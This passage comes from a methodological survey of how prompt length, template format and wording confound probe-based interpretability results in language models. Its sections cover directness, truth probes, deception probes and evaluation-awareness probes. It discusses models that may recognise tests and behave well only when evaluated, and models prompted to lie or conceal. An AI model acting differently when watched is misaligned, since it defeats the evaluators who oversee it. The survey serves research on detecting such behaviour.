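Correcting for length by regressing on log N can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose directness is exactly 1/√N and difficulty affects it only through length. Ten easy problems take 100 steps each, 45 medium ones take 400 and 45 hard ones take 1,600, so their directness is 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025. The best straight line against log N leaves residuals of +0.012 for the easy problems, −0.005 for the medium ones and +0.003 for the hard ones. The rank correlation between difficulty and directness is −1 before the correction and +0.34 after it. It becomes positive because the relationship between directness and log N is a curve, and most of the problems lie on one part of that curve.

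Gjølbye and colleagues report two checks that count against this explanation. Their residuals for directness showed little remaining trend with length, unlike those in the example. They also repeated the analysis with 1/√N in place of log N, which would remove the artefact completely. The two corrections ranked the models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.96.

Two other corrections agreed less well. One predicted log D from log N, which is appropriate if directness is proportional to a power of N. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of −0.003 with the original ranking. The other compared only problems with solutions of similar length, and its ranking had a correlation of −0.62 with the original. The gap between reasoning models and baselines on Codeforces remained under all four corrections, but its size varied. These results therefore support the existence of the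 gap more strongly than the value of +0.41 or any ranking of individual models.

The team also measured how much the Menger curvature varied along each path, which they regard as the more stable measure. On Codeforces, curvature varied less on harder problems in the reasoning models, but the strength of this correlation depended on the correction. The median correlations under the four corrections were −0.50, −0.46, −0.25 and −0.02. If these follow the order in which the paper introduces the corrections, the effect almost disappeared among problems with solutions of similar length. After the main correction, the variation in curvature was still moderately associated with length.

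Length also affected two estimates of how many dimensions a path occupies. One is the number of principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance, and this count can never exceed the number of steps. For the reasoning models on Codeforces, its median correlation with difficulty fell from +0.65 to +0.18 after the correction.

### Conversations and paths of fixed length

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, tried to remove length as a confound by choosing which hidden states to analyze. They studied conversations in which a model solved mathematics or coding tasks or acted as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop. Failed conversations were longer because of retries and stalls, so the team took one hidden state per turn, at the last token of the user's message, and numbered the states by turn.

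For each turn, Liang and colleagues computed the cosine between the latest step and the one before, where −1 means a complete reversal. The average cosine was 0.03 to 0.15 lower in failed conversations than in successful ones across all six combinations of task and model they compared. Most of the medians were negative for successful conversations too. They interpret negative values as reversals of direction, but successive steps between unrelated points around a common centre would also have an average cosine of −0.5.

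Their second measure is the slope of a straight line fitted to how widely the states have spread by each turn. Successful conversations had steeper slopes, which the team interprets as broader exploration. But this slope can still depend on the number of turns. If the spread goes 2, 4, 5 and then stays at 5, the slope is 1.5 over the first three values and 0.51 over the first six, so a longer conversation would have a lower slope even if it began the same way. Comparing successful and failed conversations at the same turn avoids this problem, and the paper plots such a comparison for the mathematics task.

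Sequence length cannot be a confound when a model always reasons in the same number of steps. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, studied a version of GPT-2 that solves school mathematics problems by passing six hidden vectors back into itself instead of writing out its reasoning. The average directness was 0.22 for correct solutions and 0.21 for incorrect ones, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.637). Six points are joined by five steps, so a random walk would have a directness of about 0.45 and unrelated points about 0.20. The measured values are much closer to the value for unrelated points. Directness did not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when length was equal, but one small model cannot show that length explains the differences found elsewhere.

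### Curvature across layers and task complexity

Prompt length can be a confound even when every path through the layers has the same number of steps. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) averaged the hidden states of each prompt's tokens at every layer and followed this average through GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. They report that the path turned more sharply for reasoning prompts and suggest that curvature tracks task complexity. The table gives the average turning angles in GPT-2, in radians, with example prompts.

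| Prompt family | Example | Average angle |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical variations | "a small cat" | 0.31 |
| Single concepts | "eagle" | 0.51 |
| Ambiguous words | "The bat flew at night" | 0.58 |
| Analogies | "king is to queen as man is to" | 0.61 |
| Reasoning | "All mammals breathe air. Dolphins are mammals. Therefore dolphins" | 0.78 |

The families were not matched for length, and the paper reports no correction for it. Judging by the examples, the angle increases with length across the last three rows. Neither length alone nor task complexity can explain why single concepts had larger angles than phrases such as "a small cat". The reasoning prompts also contain several sentences, so their averages include full stops, which can have massive activations.

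The team's controls do not address length. They shuffled the category labels, shuffled the order of the layers and ran the prompts through an untrained network. In the untrained network, the difference between families fell below 0.05 radians, which suggests that the effect depends on training. But a trained network can respond to length as well as to complexity. It would be better to compare the dolphin syllogism with three unrelated statements that have the same number of words and full stops.

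The reported numbers may also be unreliable. If the first token has a massive activation of size 1,000, averaging leaves 1,000 in a one-token prompt but only 67 in a 15-token prompt. The path jumps by that amount when the activation appears and again when it disappears, so short prompts should have much longer paths, but Pandey and colleagues report the longest paths for the reasoning prompts. The caption of their figure on ambiguous words also labels a result as "mock data", so it is unclear how much of the paper rests on real measurements.

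A simple check for length can be to compare average token counts across conditions. *Meaning Contracts* (2026), which studies how hidden states move as a sentence's meaning is refined over five levels, lists these counts at each level for four models. Sentences averaged 10 to 12 tokens at the first level and only 0.2 to 0.8 tokens more at the last, a difference unlikely to explain a large movement of the hidden states. The control sentences were about one token longer than the refined ones, so comparisons between those two sets are slightly less well matched in length than comparisons between levels.

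### Prompt length as a rival to a probe

Length can also predict the property that a probe is supposed to detect. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B and trained a probe on the hidden state of the last prompt token to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. The first attempt passed on 40% of tasks.

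| Predictor | AUROC on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state after removing the linear effect of prompt length | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Prompt length alone did clearly better than guessing, perhaps because harder tasks need longer descriptions. To remove its effect, Di Cicco predicted each of the 2,560 dimensions from the number of prompt tokens and kept the residuals. The regression used only the training tasks, so no test information entered the correction.

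A linear correction can miss some information about length, since models may represent a count along a curve. But Di Cicco also trained three kinds of nonlinear model on prompt length alone, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.657. Any length information left in the residuals is therefore unlikely to produce the probe's 0.842 by itself. The probe must be using something else, which could be the difficulty or type of the task rather than a judgement about the code the model is about to write. Di Cicco tested only one model.

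### Padding prompts to the same length

Another way to control length is to add filler to the shorter prompts. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, did this in a study of deception. The measure there is residual rank, which shows how much of a text's activation pattern lies outside its eight strongest directions. For a matrix with one row per token and singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give the strength of each direction,

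residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈)/(sum of all σ).

Residual rank depends on text length by construction. The vectors of an eight-token text span at most eight directions, so its residual rank is 0. If all the token vectors were perpendicular and had equal norm, residual rank would be 0.60 for 20 tokens and 0.80 for 40.

Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B about 20 geographical facts, once directly and once with a role-playing instruction to give a false answer. The role-playing prompts were longer, and their average residual rank was 1.489 times that of the direct prompts. Nyoma then put repeated copies of "Note:" before each direct prompt until the token counts matched. The ratio fell to 1.326, but the role-playing prompt still had the higher rank for all 20 facts. Nyoma concludes that the gap reflects deception rather than length.

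The filler raised the honest average from 0.160 to 0.179, which closed about a quarter of the gap to the lie prompts' 0.238. Ordinary text of the same length might have closed more, because repeated tokens add few new directions. For example, if 20 honest tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1, adding 20 copies of another such vector creates one strong direction with a singular value of √20, or 4.47. Residual rank then falls from 0.60 to 0.53, whereas 40 different tokens would have 0.80. In a real model the copies are not identical, because their positions and contexts differ, and residual rank rose slightly. Even so, a repetitive prompt is not comparable with one full of varied instructions just because they have the same number of tokens.

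Filler can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to length. Nyoma trained deception probes on one model and tested them on others. Each hidden state was described by its similarity to a shared set of neutral prompts. When the prompts were padded, the AUROC stayed at 0.87 to 0.90 for transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2, but fell from 0.96 to nearly 0 for transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3, where the probe ranked almost every honest prompt as more deceptive than the lies. The padding also pushed Phi-3's honest and deceptive states unusually far apart. Nyoma says the effects of length and padding cannot be separated here. Adding the same filler to both kinds of prompt would help show what the filler does by itself.

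Another experiment in the same paper needed no filler because its two instructions were nearly equal in length. Models played a game in which they had to either help a teammate or make an opponent believe something false. Residual rank was higher for the lie in all 24 pairs for Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 for Phi-3. This is better evidence against length as the explanation, although the instructions also differ in wording. When Nyoma also told the models to conceal the lie, residual rank rose further, but that prompt was longer, and Nyoma does not attribute the rise to concealment.

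### Output length as something the model represents

Matching the prompts does not remove every effect of length, because hidden states also contain information about text the model has not yet written. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict response length in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used five sets of ordinary questions and two counting tasks.

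At the last prompt token, the probe's average error on the ordinary questions was 57–88% of the error from always guessing the median length. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's probe was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for the median. A regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary was off by 51 tokens, so surface features of the prompt account for about half of the improvement. Some error is unavoidable because the model's responses to the same prompt varied in length by about 35 tokens.

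The hidden states also carried new information as the response progressed. A second probe predicted at every position how many tokens remained, with an average error of 37 tokens on the same problems, compared with 44 when counting down from the first probe's estimate. In Qwen3-4B, the predicted remainder rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", but barely changed at comparable positions. The model may represent that more work lies ahead, or the probe may have learned that "Wait" tends to come long before the end.

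Merzouk and colleagues then added the probe's direction to layer 24 of Llama during generation. Depending on the sign and strength of the addition, the average response shrank from 227 tokens to 155 or grew to 283. They did not compare this with adding a random direction, and the same method gave erratic results at two earlier layers. The experiment therefore suggests that the direction can influence length, but not that it normally helps determine when the model stops.

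Expected output length can still confound studies of other properties. Models often refuse a harmful request in a sentence or two but answer a harmless one at length, so a probe for harmfulness at the last prompt token might partly detect how long the response will be. Di Cicco's probe for correct code has a similar weakness. The model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, so a longer program would have been cut off and would probably have failed. The probe could then predict some failures just by detecting that a long response was coming, even after the correction for prompt length. Repeating the test without the attempts that reached the limit would show how much this affects the probe's accuracy.

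## Shared prompt formatting

A template that all prompts share, such as "[Thing] is" in the GPT-2 controversy test, raises every cosine similarity but cannot separate categories by itself. If each category has its own template, the templates alone can separate the categories, even when the model represents the items similarly.

### One template, or one per category

Suppose each hidden state has a part of length 10 that all prompts share, a part of length 3 that comes from its category's template, and a part of length 1 specific to the item, all perpendicular. Two prompts from the same category have a cosine similarity of 109/110, or 0.99, and two from different categories have 100/110, or 0.91. All the similarities are high, and those within a category are only slightly higher than those between categories.

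The usual remedy for a shared template is to subtract the mean hidden state. With many prompts, half in each category, this changes the cosines to about 0.82 within a category and −0.82 between categories. A plot would show two tight, opposite clusters, although the items have nothing in common. Subtracting the mean removes what all the prompts share, but it makes differences between templates as visible as differences in meaning.

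A shared template can also change how much a probe finds. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes to read properties such as a word's last letter in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They put the same words into a question about the property, a sentence that only mentioned the word, and a frame that ended in "The answer is" without asking anything. At the prompt's last token, probes did better after the question than after the plain sentence. For the last letter, about 70% of this gain depended on asking for that letter, 8% came from asking any question about the word's characters, and the remaining fifth or so came from ending the prompt where an answer is expected. For the first letter, most of the gain came from this kind of ending.

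Even changing the start of the sentence frame from "The word" to "In the word" raised probe accuracy at the word's own tokens by 2 to 5 percentage points.

### Probes for evaluation

Templates that differ by category are a particular problem in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability might behave well only when it is being tested. Researchers have looked for the ability by training probes to separate benchmark questions from users' chat messages. But benchmark questions usually have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, and chat messages do not. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the layout.

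Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested this by crossing context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or casual), which gives four groups of prompts:

- Benchmark-format evaluation prompts came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, science and school mathematics.
- Casual deployment prompts were the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats.
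- Benchmark-format deployment prompts were ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
- Casual evaluation prompts were the first turns of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about conversations.

Length was another possible explanation, because the benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters and the chat messages 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark prompts into 30 bins by length and matched the number of chat messages to the number of benchmark prompts in each bin. This left 1,076 prompts in each group.

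The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Standard training used only benchmark-format evaluation prompts and casual deployment prompts, as in earlier work. Paired training used all four groups, so that format no longer predicted context. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Standard training | Paired training |
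|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's predictions followed format almost perfectly. It classified 94.5% of the deployment prompts in benchmark format as evaluation, and every casual evaluation prompt as deployment. If the four groups were the same size, its accuracy would be 51%, close to chance. Results at other layers were nearly identical.

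When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote chat messages in a formal, academic tone but left them free-form, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so it was responding to layout rather than tone. DeepSeek-V3 had also filled in answers in some of the multiple-choice rewrites, which hid part of the format effect. The probe classified 55–70% of the rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers and 94–95% afterwards.

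### What the paired probe may have learned

Paired training cut the error on benchmark-format deployment prompts from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova interprets this as the probe learning context once format no longer predicts the answer. But the study tested only one model, and two of the four groups are stand-ins for prompts that are hard to find.

The labels record where a prompt came from, which may not be clear from its text. A person would probably also mistake a user's question for a test question after DeepSeek-V3 had added four lettered options to it. The opening line of a conversation may contain no sign of a test, yet the paired probe classified every held-out MuTual line as evaluation.

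The probe may have learned to recognise the datasets instead. Both deployment groups come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation group does, so detecting ShareGPT text would separate evaluation from deployment almost perfectly. Length may also have helped the probe, because the MuTual lines are shorter than the other prompts and the length matching covered only the two groups in standard training.

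Another of Devbunova's results supports this suspicion. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks, as evaluation. Like the MuTual lines, these prompts come from evaluation datasets, but from sources that were not in the probes' training data. Devbunova concludes only that such probes should not serve as general safety monitors. A direct test would train probes on some evaluation datasets and test them on others in the same format.

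There is independent evidence that paired training can work in principle. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) first explains why accuracy cannot reveal whether a score also depends on an unwanted property. Let T be 1 if a text has the concept and 0 if not, and let N be 1 if it has the unwanted property and 0 if not. The scores T and T + 0.5N both have an AUROC of 1, because every text with the concept scores at least 1 and every other text scores at most 0.5, but only the second score changes when N changes.

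Klein then trained probes in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B to detect the sentiment of product reviews. Reviewers refer to themselves about equally often in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), but Klein selected training samples in which 90% of the negative reviews and 10% of the positive ones contained a self-reference. For probes trained on these samples, adding or removing a self-reference, as in changing "Would recommend" to "I would recommend", typically shifted the score by 12–17% of the gap between negative and positive reviews. For the most accurate probes trained on balanced samples, the average shift was at most 8% in either direction.

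Balancing did not always remove the effect. In restaurant reviews, changing only the opinion of the food still shifted some probes' scores for service by up to 28% of the gap. The models themselves represented the two opinions in similar directions (cosines of 0.65 to 0.83), so a probe for one partly measured the other. A probe for evaluation could have the same problem if a model represents tests and test-like layouts in similar directions.

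### Evaluation probes in other models

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Devbunova's four groups to test whether models could identify evaluation prompts when asked directly. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of 0.622. Gemma 2 9B Instruct fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, where format and context are correlated, to 0.508 on the four groups, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491. The format effect is therefore not specific to probes or to Llama.

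Probes might avoid this confound if their training prompts differ only in context. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed difference-of-means directions from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. In all six models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction separated evaluation from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions did not match this. However, at several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the computed direction's AUROC fell below 0.5, so it ranked the prompts the wrong way round.

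The training pairs could not have made the direction sensitive to a benchmark's layout. But the test compared user conversations with questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark, so the AUROC could reflect differences in source, format or context.

Nayan and colleagues came closer to a fair test by training probes on separate pairs of prompts and applying them to Devbunova's groups in ten Gemma models. The highest AUROC in each model was between 0.63 and 0.75. These figures are probably too high, because they come from the best of dozens of layers, and the average over layers was only 0.46 to 0.60. The results are consistent with a weak signal that does not depend on format, though the datasets still differ.

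Prompt format can also make individual features misleading. One feature in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 3 1B Instruct responds mainly to casual format, but it could be mistaken for an evaluation detector because its average activation was 23.1 on evaluation prompts and 15.9 on deployment prompts. On benchmark-format prompts, it averaged 1.6 for evaluation and 1.0 to 2.7 for deployment, while on casual prompts it averaged 44.6 for evaluation and 13.8 to 46.6 for deployment, depending on the version of the prompts.

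Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that models represent evaluation independently of format. In Gemma 2 9B Instruct, a probe trained on the original prompts of another dataset kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after rewrites that pushed the model's own answers below chance. But each rewrite added the same text to every prompt, such as an instruction to answer in a certain layout, and shared text cannot remove an existing format difference between the groups. The result therefore shows only that the probe still works when shared text is added.

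Studies of reasoning have the same difficulty when they take each type of reasoning from a different benchmark. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, the deductive problems all came from LogiQA, the inductive ones from ARC and the abductive ones from αNLI, so the probe's perfect accuracy could come from differences between the benchmarks alone. The αNLI problems have two answer options and the others have four, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways, since the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly. To separate reasoning from format, a study would need several benchmarks for each type of reasoning, or problems of different types in the same style.

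### An abstract–concrete division that outlasted its templates

Sometimes a division between categories remains after the templates change. One experiment used Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, to compare 10 abstract terms, such as "censorship" and "immigration policy", with 10 concrete ones, such as "limestone" and "volcano". In the original prompts, the template for abstract terms mentioned a debate over the topic and the template for concrete terms mentioned a thing's components, so the template wording alone could have produced the division.

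The Jaccard index measured the overlap between the sets of sparse autoencoder features that the two categories activated at layer 15. It is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If abstract terms activate features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and concrete terms activate 4, 5 and 6, they share one feature out of six, so the index is 0.17. The index is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets, so a lower value means a sharper division between the categories.

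The researcher then put all 20 terms into four neutral frames, such as a request to describe the item, and also tried the terms alone and in about 280 Wikipedia sentences.

| Context | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Original templates, one per category | 0.059 |
| Average of the original templates and the four shared frames | 0.169 |
| Term alone | 0.154 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.325 |

Judging by the average of about 0.20 across the four shared frames, the original templates made the division between the two categories look much sharper than it was. But the templates did not create all of it, since the two categories still activated largely different features with the same surrounding wording or none.

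It is less clear how much of the remaining division comes from meaning, because the Jaccard index also depends on how many features are active. If each category activated a random share p of the available features, the expected index would be p/(2 − p), which is 0.05 when p is 10% and 0.33 when p is 50%. The original template activated only 90 features for the abstract terms, compared with 244 to 288 in the shared frames, so the larger sets could account for part of the rise from 0.059. The varied Wikipedia sentences would also activate more features, which could help explain their higher overlap.

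The experiment also lacks a comparison with two random groups of 10 terms, which would have some different features too. The closest available comparison is an earlier result from the same model, in which the positive–negative and animate–inanimate divisions had indices of 0.28 to 0.29, which the researcher considered weak. The Wikipedia figure of 0.325 is higher, but it comes from a different method that reads the hidden state at the target word instead of the last token.

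Seventy-five features favoured the same category in at least four of the five frames, 57 for concrete terms and 18 for abstract ones. All 75 were also active in the Wikipedia sentences, but the researcher did not check whether they still favoured the same category there. About 30% of them seemed to reflect accidents of the word list. For example, one responded to the letter m, which several of the concrete words contain.

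Changing the frame leaves the words the same, so it cannot expose such accidents or rule out word frequency or token count as explanations. Half of the terms had more than one token. A new list of words, matched for frequency and token count, would better test whether the division depends on meaning.

### Surface form and topic

Either form or meaning can also seem to dominate, depending on which part of the activations a researcher examines. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compares GPT-2 Small with Gemma 2 9B on 688 short texts in seven categories, including mathematics, Python, formal writing and conversation. Most of the content appeared in three surface forms; a mathematical statement, for instance, could appear in symbols, words or prose.

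The analysis began with specialist features, which respond much more strongly to one kind of text than to others. Different forms of the same topic shared few of these features, with an average Jaccard index of 0.151 in GPT-2 and 0.181 in Gemma, and shared none in about a third of the comparisons. By this measure, the models seem to organise text by form.

By contrast, the vectors of all feature activations were more similar when texts shared a topic. In GPT-2, texts on the same topic had an average cosine of 0.503, compared with 0.137 for texts on different topics. In Gemma, the averages were 0.825 and 0.695. The two findings are compatible because a few features can respond to notation while many others respond to what the versions have in common.

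The clustering is weaker evidence for meaning than it appears, because several of the "topics" are formats or styles. Python code has its own punctuation and layout, and formal writing differs from conversation mainly in tone. Two versions of a Python program can therefore have similar activations because both look like programs. A stricter test would use the same content written in every style, so that each style occurred equally often with each topic.

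### Truth probes and negation

The word "not" can be enough to confound a truth probe. Researchers often train these probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". A probe trained this way may learn only whether the city and the country belong together. That matches truth when the statements are affirmative, but negation reverses the relationship. "The city of Paris is not in France" is false because Paris and France belong together.

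In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found this reversal in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained a probe at every layer on affirmative statements about cities and tested it on negated ones. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes in the middle layers worked on both.

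A two-part model explains the change. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let q be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the probe's score is

score = g·t + p·q·t,

where g is the strength of a general truth signal and p is the strength of a signal that reverses under negation. For affirmative statements the score is (g + p)t, which always has the right sign if g and p are positive. For negated statements it is (g − p)t, which has the wrong sign whenever p is larger than g.

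Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each signal explained. At layer 7, the reversing signal explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general signal dominated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot distinguish the two signals, and this failure does not show up in its accuracy on those statements.

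### Model strength or choice of layer

An earlier study attributes failures on negation to the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. Stronger models generally did better:

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negated statements |
|---|---|
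| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently and that simple probes can find it. The probes detected something the model had learned, since their AUROCs were only 0.50 to 0.58 on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and the team reports good transfer to question answering.

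However, the choice of layer may explain part of the trend. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the general and reversing signals about equally strong. A probe at that layer could easily succeed on some topics and fail on others, even if later layers handled negation well. Bao and colleagues also counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe barely better than chance would pass. Repeating their comparison at every layer would show whether weaker models lack a consistent truth direction or only develop it in later layers.

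### Instructions and tasks

Truth directions also change when every statement is put into the same new template. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions under the two templates were almost perpendicular. Because the prompts ended in different punctuation marks, they repeated the test with a full stop at the end of both and found consistent results in the layers where truth directions appear.

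Differently worded instructions gave similar directions, so the change seems to depend on asking for a judgement rather than on the exact words. Adding an instruction could also improve transfer. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic identified true factual statements with an average AUROC of 0.96 with an instruction, but transferred only weakly without one. A truth direction found using statements without an instruction may therefore be the wrong one for a model that is answering questions.

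*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that superficial changes in how statements were presented made true and false ones harder to separate, across several probing methods, model families and datasets. The paper concludes that models' representations of truth depend partly on how closely a statement resembles their training data.

Truth probes can also fail when the task changes. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets covering general knowledge, biology, reading comprehension and mathematics. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, and probes usually transferred poorly. The exceptions were similar tasks, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions, whose directions had a cosine above 0.7. In a plot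 of the hidden states, the tasks formed separate clusters, and right and wrong answers were less clearly separated.

"Orthogonal" overstates this result. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3, for example, would indicate substantial overlap. The datasets differ in layout and answer type as well as subject. SQuAD supplies a passage to read, while GSM8K poses math word problems, so format could explain part of the failure to transfer. Training on all the other tasks together did not fix that failure, and it did not separate format from subject.

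These findings do not directly contradict those of Bao and colleagues, because a probe that detects false statements in a prompt may not detect mistakes in the model's own answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have both general truth directions and directions specific to one domain, so a probe's success depends on which kind it has learned. The paper predicts transfer using a version of cosine similarity that accounts for how the hidden states are spread. This measure explained at least 95% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 35% in Azizian and colleagues' experiments. Low cosine similarity between probes can therefore make their truth signals look more separate than they are.

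In the paper's interventions, domain-specific directions steered the model's output better than general ones. One explanation the paper offers is that a general direction may combine several specific ones, and that a probe can read this combination even though the model does not use it as a single signal.

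## How much a result depends on the wording of one prompt

Using the same template for every group of prompts removes format differences between groups, but the researcher still has to choose one template from many. If another reasonable wording would give a different answer, a result from a single wording depends on the wording as much as on the model. Researchers can measure this dependence by repeating the same analysis with many wordings.

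### One method, 36 framings

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, did this for evaluation awareness. Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by taking the difference-of-means direction between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe real use, then scoring the model by how well this direction separates other test and deployment prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that such scores rise with model size, while Manek (2026) reported the opposite.

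Noël wrote six openings that announce a test and six that describe real use, then paired each test opening with each real-use opening to make 36 framings. The task text after the openings was always identical. Noël scored each direction on 400 other prompts, using the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so an AUROC of 0.7 and one of 0.3 both give a score of 0.2.

The main analysis used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Across the 36 framings, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 framings and negative for 15. The table shows three framings that share the same test opening, which describes a trial monitored by human supervisors.

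| Deployment opening | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The strong negative correlation in the last row comes entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have almost the same score. With only four models, one unusual value can determine the sign of the correlation.

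Noël checked whether the trends were noise by randomly splitting the scoring prompts in half and computing each framing's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a correction for the smaller number of prompts in each half. The slopes therefore depend on the framing and not on which scoring prompts Noël used. But both halves used the same four models, so this check cannot show that a framing would produce the same trend in other models.

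### What the directions share

The directions also depended on the framing. Pairs of directions built from the same framing but different task texts had an average cosine of 0.9995, while pairs from different framings averaged 0.3749, an angle of about 68°.

The near-perfect agreement within a framing follows from the design, because both groups contain the same tasks. If each hidden state is the sum of a part from the opening and a part from the task text, the subtraction cancels the task part. Even a direction built from one task text had a cosine of 0.9925 with the full direction. Manek's prompts varied in wording from item to item, and a direction built from one item had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction.

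Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a part common to all framings, 39.9% to the test opening and 31.5% to the deployment opening. If these parts are perpendicular, two directions with no opening in common have a cosine of about 0.27, two with the same deployment opening 0.59, and two with the same test opening 0.67. Each framing shares its test opening with five others, its deployment opening with five, and neither with 25, so the average cosine is 0.375, which matches the measured value. Directions from framings with no opening in common are therefore less similar than the average implies.

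A cosine of 0.27 is still far above chance in a space of this size. The common part could represent evaluation or something else that the test openings share, such as talk of supervision.

### Reliability across framings

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for measurements that depend on the conditions under which they are made. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it for psychological and educational tests. For example, a student's essay mark depends on the student, the question and the marker. Conditions such as the question and the marker are called facets, and the method estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each facet and from their combinations.

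Here the aim is to compare models, and the facets are framings and items. A framing that raises every model's score equally does not affect the ranking. A framing that raises some models' scores and lowers others' does, and the model-by-framing variance measures this effect. When a researcher averages scores over k framings and n blocks of items, the reliability of the comparison is

reliability = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × framing)/k + σ²(model × item)/n + σ²(rest)/(kn)].

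It runs from 0, where the differences between average scores come entirely from the choice of framings and items, to 1, where they come entirely from the models.

Suppose the model variance is 1, the model-by-framing variance is 2.25 and the other terms are negligible. One framing gives a reliability of 1/(1 + 2.25), or 0.31. Four framings give 1/(1 + 2.25/4), or 0.64. Nine give 1/(1 + 2.25/9), or 0.80, which is a conventional standard for a dependable measurement.

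Adding items does not reduce the model-by-framing term, which is divided by the number of framings, k, and not by the number of items, n. If the same case also has a model-by-item variance of 0.17, the reliability with one framing and one block of items is 0.29. Unlimited items raise it only to 0.31, while nine framings with a single block raise it to 0.70. Extra items give a more precise estimate of how each model responds to one framing, but another framing might still rank the models differently.

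Differences between the Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. The model-by-framing variance was 13.4 times the model-by-item variance. With one framing and one block of items, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items with one framing would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited framings with one block of items to 0.541. By the formula, a reliability of 0.021 means that the model-by-framing variance was about 47 times the model variance, a much worse ratio than in the example.

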